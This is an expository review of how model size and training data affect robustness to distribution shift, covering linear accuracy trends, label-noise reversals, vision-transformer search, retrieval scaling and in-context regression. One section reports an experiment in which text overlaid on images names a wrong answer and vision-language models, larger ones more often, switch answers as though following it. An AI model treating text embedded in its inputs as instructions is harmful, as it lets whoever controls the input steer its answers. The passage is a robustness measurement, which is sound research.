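When a language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, its average training loss is close to its loss on new text, because the loss on each passage is computed before that passage has changed the parameters. A single pass also does not fit the text exactly, which would require a probability near 1 for every word that actually came next. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse this kind of pretraining in a simplified transformer, with new data at every step. They leave overfitting to repeated data for later work.

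Such a model has no direct counterpart to the term n/R_k, which is the error from noise stored in the minor directions. The ratios sᵢ/vᵢ still matter because they apply to any error, not only error from fitted noise.

### A straight line between two accuracies

Several studies have compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on an original test set and a shifted one. Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that an extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to go with 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported similar linear trends across many datasets and models, which they called "accuracy on the line". Where the trend holds, a practitioner can rank models for the shifted data using only data from the training distribution. The models may still be much less accurate on the shifted data than on the original test set.

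According to Sanyal and colleagues, one later study found a curve instead of a line when the mix of subgroups changed, and two others found that the trend held on most datasets but not all.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a linear relation for unpenalised random feature models of varying width N, which follows from the earlier formula A + B × n/(N − n). Write A and B for the values without a shift, and A′ and B′ for those with one. Eliminating the width gives

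shifted error = (A′ − A × B′/B) + (B′/B) × in-distribution error.

If the average input variance does not change, the slope is

B′/B = (ω + average of sᵢκ/(vᵢ + κ)) / (ω + average of vᵢκ/(vᵢ + κ)).

Here ω again measures how nonlinear the activation function is. The fraction of the true weight that the model misses, κ/(vᵢ + κ), is largest where the training variance is small. A hard shift therefore increases the numerator and makes the slope greater than 1, whereas an easy shift decreases it and makes the slope less than 1.

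In the earlier example with two training variances, the slope is 0.91 for the easy shift θ = 2, and 1.14 and 1.23 for the hard shifts θ = 0 and θ = −1. If widening a network lowers its in-distribution error by 0.1, its shifted error therefore falls by 0.091, 0.114 or 0.123 respectively. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In the published ImageNet results that Tripuraneni and colleagues plot, the slope is above 1 for a set of greyscale images and below 1 for a set of images on which human annotators largely agreed.

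The relation no longer holds when the network has fewer hidden units than training examples, because κ then changes with the width. A very narrow network predicts almost zero, so its error is about 1 on both populations. For θ = −1, the line through the wide networks gives a shifted error of about 1.30 at the same in-distribution error. A line fitted to large models can therefore give the wrong shifted error for a very small one.

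A small fixed penalty leaves the line nearly straight, but tuning the penalty has a larger effect. In one calculation, with training variances of 4 and 1/4 and label noise of variance 1, Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best penalty at each width. The shifted error never rose with width when they tuned the penalty on the shifted distribution, but when they tuned it on the training distribution, the shifted error for some hard shifts rose over part of the range of widths and then fell. The two penalties become equal as the width approaches infinity.

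The theorem is a limited explanation of the trend in image classifiers. The theorem's line comes entirely from one source of variance, which shrinks as width grows. The benchmark classifiers also differed in architecture and training method, and they were evaluated on accuracy rather than squared error.

### How memorised noise can reverse the trend

The theorem allows label noise, and the noise variance does not appear in the slope. Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless found that noisy labels can make the relation negative, so that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst after the shift. Their explanation requires that the models fit the noise exactly and that the data have many nuisance features, which do not help to determine the label.

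They prove a lower bound for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses q nuisance features, with weights of absolute size between τ and M. The shift adds a random amount to each of these features and leaves the signal features alone. The added amounts are independent with spread σ, and γ measures how far they push, on average, against the signs of the learned weights. Take an input that the classifier labels positive, and let C be the largest output it gives to any input. If qτγ exceeds C, the shift changes the label to negative with a probability of at least

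1 − exp(−q(τγ − C/q)²/(2σ²M²)).

With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, the bound is 32% for 50 nuisance features and 99.9% for 100. The average push grows in proportion to q and its random part only as √q, so many small weights can together overturn a confident prediction.

A classifier trained on clean labels gains little from using nuisance features. Flipped labels contradict the signal, so the classifier can fit them only through other features. A larger dataset contains more flipped labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features with larger weights. Its estimate of the signal also improves, which raises accuracy on new data from the training distribution. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% flipped labels, more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, whereas both rose when no labels were flipped.

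Sanyal and colleagues tailored the shift in this simulation to the trained classifier. For nearly all nuisance features, they set the mean of the shift to 0.25 in the direction opposite to the learned weight. With 100 equal weights of size τ, such a shift moves the output by 25τ, whereas one with random signs would typically move it by about 2.5τ. As they turned the mean away from this worst direction, the relation between the two accuracies gradually became positive again. There is no reason to expect natural shifts to align so precisely with memorised noise.

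The image experiments are better evidence because their shifts did not depend on the trained model. In the first, networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not, and colour was correlated with the label more strongly in training than at test time. The networks ranged in width from 16 to 2,048 units, and all had zero training error. The two accuracies were positively related at low levels of label noise and negatively at high levels.

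In the satellite experiment, 90% of the training images followed a fixed, artificial pairing between the region of the world and the label. The test images came from a later period and did not have this pairing.

| Training labels | Fit | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| clean | exact | positive |
| noisy | exact | negative |
| noisy | not exact | positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
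| noisy, no pairing of region and label | not stated | almost none |

The reversal in this experiment therefore needed both the spurious feature and memorised noise. The random feature theorem assumes true weights that are random with equal spread in every direction, so it has no spurious feature, which may be why its slope is never negative. The positive trend returned when early stopping, stronger penalties or narrower layers kept a network from fitting every noisy label. A corruption probability of 0.5 is far higher than one would expect in most labelled datasets, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

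In the clean-label result, region was a strong spurious feature for all of the networks, yet the more accurate ones still did better after the shift. A positive trend can appear when every model relies on the same cue to a similar degree, so it is not evidence that a benchmark lacks spurious features or that the best models ignore them. The 194 vision-language models discussed earlier support this, since their ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted their worst-group accuracy.

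### Three thousand architectures with similar accuracy

The trend concerns models whose in-distribution accuracy varies widely. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied models within a much narrower range. They sampled 1,000 architectures from each of three supernets, large networks designed so that smaller ones can be extracted without retraining. They tested all 3,000 on ImageNet and on eight shifted datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and generated images.

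The number of parameters had an average rank correlation of 0.46 with in-distribution accuracy and 0.36 with shifted accuracy. Ignoring ties, this means the larger of two networks was more accurate about 73% of the time on ordinary images and 68% of the time on shifted ones. Both correlations varied a lot between supernets and datasets. Parameter count still predicted shifted accuracy better than any of the seven specialised measures tested, which are designed to rank architectures without training them.

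Of the measures of model size, embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each image patch, had the strongest relation with shifted accuracy. The correlation was only 0.19 for the number of layers, 0.09 for the relative width of the feed-forward layers and 0.07 for the number of attention heads. Embedding dimension is the closest of these to the width N in the random feature model, though here every layer is trained. Ho and colleagues suggest that wider embeddings pick up more fine detail, and found that networks with wider embeddings did better on images with the coarse structure removed.

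Widening the embedding of a standard transformer from 768 to 840 raised its parameter count from 87.5 to 98.6 million and its accuracy on artistic renditions from 41.6% to 48.3%. A standard model with 306 million parameters reached only 44.3%. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small change. The paper reports exactly the same accuracy, 48.28%, for a widened network of a different design, so the figure needs checking.

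Ho and colleagues also conclude that in-distribution accuracy is not a very good guide to shifted accuracy. This conflicts with the linear trend less than it seems to. Within a supernet, accuracy ranged on average over 1.4 points in distribution and 3.8 points under shift. Among models this similar, small differences unrelated to the trend can easily change the ranking, even if the trend holds between models that are 20 points apart. Networks cut from one supernet also share weights, so they are not 1,000 independent training runs. The result is most relevant to someone choosing between models of nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, who can gain several points on shifted data by testing the models on it.

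### Model size and data size in text retrieval

Larger models are often trained on more data, and experiments on dense retrieval separate the two factors. A dense retrieval model turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage. They tested the English models on web searches like those in training and on 18 other datasets covering nine retrieval tasks.

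Loss on the shifted datasets fell smoothly as model size and data size increased, following a power law plus a constant. The paper reports that performance on shifted data depends more on data size, while in-distribution performance depends more on model size. The next table uses the paper's joint formula for model size and data size. The losses are values on the fitted curves, not individual measurements. The first loss is an average over the shifted datasets and a test on deliberately altered documents.

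| Change | Shifted and adversarial loss | In-distribution loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 82 million parameters, with 480,000 pairs | 0.59 to 0.36 | 0.41 to 0.10 |
| 30,000 to 480,000 pairs, with 82 million parameters | 0.46 to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.10 |

In absolute terms, the table supports the paper's claim. More data lowers the shifted loss more than the in-distribution loss, while a larger model lowers the in-distribution loss more. In percentage terms, however, the in-distribution loss falls more with either change. Someone who tracks only that loss would overestimate how much a larger model helps under shift. By the same formula, doubling the model size reduces the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 23% in distribution, but by 7% on the shifted tests.

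Training queries written by a language model gave performance under distribution shift comparable to that from human annotation, although human annotation remained the best. Liu and colleagues also extrapolate to models with 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times the size of the largest they trained, so the prediction is very uncertain.

### Larger vision-language models and misleading text

Retrieval models and vision transformers generally gained from size. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for a different measure, the share of answers that change when the image changes. They asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images before and after moving, rotating or cropping the images or placing text on them. The text named an answer option that the model had not chosen for the original image.

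| Model | Accuracy on original images | Answers changed by text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 47.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.0% | 31.6% |

Every larger Qwen3-VL model changed its answer more often than the 2B model, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. The 8B model's rate was only 0.4 points higher than the 2B model's, which is within the variation between runs. Wani and colleagues do not rely on the 32B model, because its accuracy on the original images was unusually low under their scoring method. The clearest comparison in this family is between the 2B and 4B models, and the two Gemma-3 models show a similar rise. On MMMU, a benchmark of harder questions from many academic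 subjects, every larger Qwen3-VL model was again less stable than the smallest.

The content of the text explains much of the effect. In the 2B model, text naming an answer changed 19.2% of the answers, random strings in the same place changed 6.4%, and empty boxes changed 4.3%, so covering part of the image accounts for little of the change. The model reads the text and sometimes treats it as an instruction, so better reading ability can make it more vulnerable to this shift.

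A changed answer may be correct. In one set of 10,430 trials with the 2B model, text turned 685 correct answers into wrong ones and 881 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.6% to 63.5%, although about 15% of the answers changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. Some mistakes were corrected because the text never supports the model's original answer, so when that answer is wrong, the text sometimes names the correct option. The experiment measures stability, and its results do not show that larger models have lower accuracy on shifted images.

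### Learning a regression from the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters, which is known as in-context learning. The distribution of prompts can then differ between pretraining and test time. Linear regression again permits exact formulas. Each prompt contains example inputs with labels generated by that prompt's own true weights, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict.

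Bordelon and colleagues study a transformer with L layers of linear attention, which combine the examples in the prompt without the usual softmax. In the simplified version, the layers carry out L steps of gradient descent on the examples. Pretraining determines a matrix Γ that sets the step size in each direction.

Suppose all pretraining prompts have the same input covariance. With very long prompts, pretraining then finds the step that solves the regression in one go, by scaling each direction by the inverse of its pretraining variance vᵢ. One layer is enough for zero error, and more layers bring no benefit. If the prompts at test time have variance sᵢ in the same directions, the formula for the shifted error simplifies to

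Σ aᵢsᵢ(1 − sᵢ/vᵢ)^(2L),

where aᵢ is the mean square of the true weight in direction i. The next table gives the error in one direction as a fraction of the signal there.

| Test variance / pretraining variance | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The examples in the prompt and the new input come from the same shifted population, so ordinary regression on the prompt would make no error. The transformer fails because its parameters still contain the variances from training. Each extra layer reduces the error if the new variance is less than twice the training variance, but increases it if the new variance is larger than that. When Bordelon and colleagues simulated rotating the covariance instead of rescaling it, the error grew with the rotation at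 every depth they tried.

If every pretraining prompt has a differently rotated covariance, no single matrix Γ can match all the prompts, and pretraining instead settles on the same step size in every direction. The model then carries out plain gradient descent, which works equally well for any rotation. Gradient descent needs many steps to learn low-variance directions, so extra layers now help even with unlimited examples in the prompt.

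When the variances follow a power law, the loss contains separate terms for depth and width, L^(−β) and N^(−νβ), where L is the number of layers and N is now the width of the transformer. The exponent β depends on how much of the signal lies in low-variance directions, and ν on how quickly the variances fall. If β is 1, doubling L halves the first term, but widening the model does not change it. The best depth for a given computing budget grows as N^ν.

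Varied pretraining data protects the model only against the kinds of shift that the data contain, so rotating the covariance does not protect it against a large increase in scale. If the largest variance is 1, pretraining produces a step size of about 1, and plain gradient descent with that step diverges in any direction whose variance exceeds 2. A deep model would therefore still fail on prompts with a much larger scale.

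### A guarantee that grows with the attention heads

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider a different shift in the same kind of task. The inputs keep their distribution, but the distribution of the true weights moves by up to a distance ρ, measured by how far one would have to move its probability mass. The relation between input and label therefore changes, though the examples in the prompt reveal the new relation. In a model with a single layer of linear attention, the worst error over all such shifts is at most the unshifted error plus

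C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

and a remainder of order 1/N. Here d is the number of input features, m is the dimension of each attention head and N is the number of examples in the prompt. If the first term dominates, the shift that the model can tolerate for a given rise in error grows with the square root of m, so heads four times as large tolerate twice the shift.

The second term does not contain m, so increasing m helps only up to a limit. With the paper's value of C₂ = 1/2, a prompt of 100 examples and an allowed rise in error of 0.1, the guarantee cannot cover a distance above 1.41, however large the heads are. More examples in the prompt raise this limit.

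The role of m also depends on a condition on how steeply the error changes with the true weights. Zhang and colleagues checked their key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, so the open question is how well the condition describes real models. They also show in a lemma that the fully trained model predicts exactly as ridge regression does, with a penalty set by the noise and the spread of the weights in pretraining. That predictor does not involve m, so the bound fits best when limited capacity keeps a model from reaching this solution.

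In simulations with head dimensions m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as m^0.453, close to the predicted m^0.5. Over the whole range, it increased twelvefold, compared with a predicted sixteenfold. The simulations used uneven input variances, heavy-tailed noise and only 10 or 20 examples per prompt, so the agreement does not depend on ideal conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They describe the results as qualitative evidence consistent with the theory, and found that size can make a model more robust only if the model can already learn from examples in the prompt. These results support a square-root law much more weakly than the simulations do. Models from different families also differ in depth, training data and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention-head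 dimension.

### Why size helps in some tests and not in others

In a random feature model, extra width only reduces variance, which lowers the error on both populations. A larger trained network can also use features that a smaller one cannot. Whether this lowers the shifted error depends on how well those features predict the label at test time. Finer image detail may still identify an object in a sketch, but a network that reads text can be misled by a wrong answer written across the picture.

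Training data influence which of these effects dominates. In the regression task, extra layers help only when the covariance varies across long prompts. The retrieval experiments fit this pattern loosely, because more data reduced the shifted loss more than the in-distribution loss. They do not test it directly, because Liu and colleagues varied the number of training pairs, not their diversity.

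The comparisons also differ in what else changes with model size. The retrieval study varied model size and data size separately, and the vision transformers from each supernet came from a single training run. Members of publicly released families such as Qwen3-VL may differ in training as well as in number of parameters, so a fall in stability from one released model to the next cannot be attributed to size alone.
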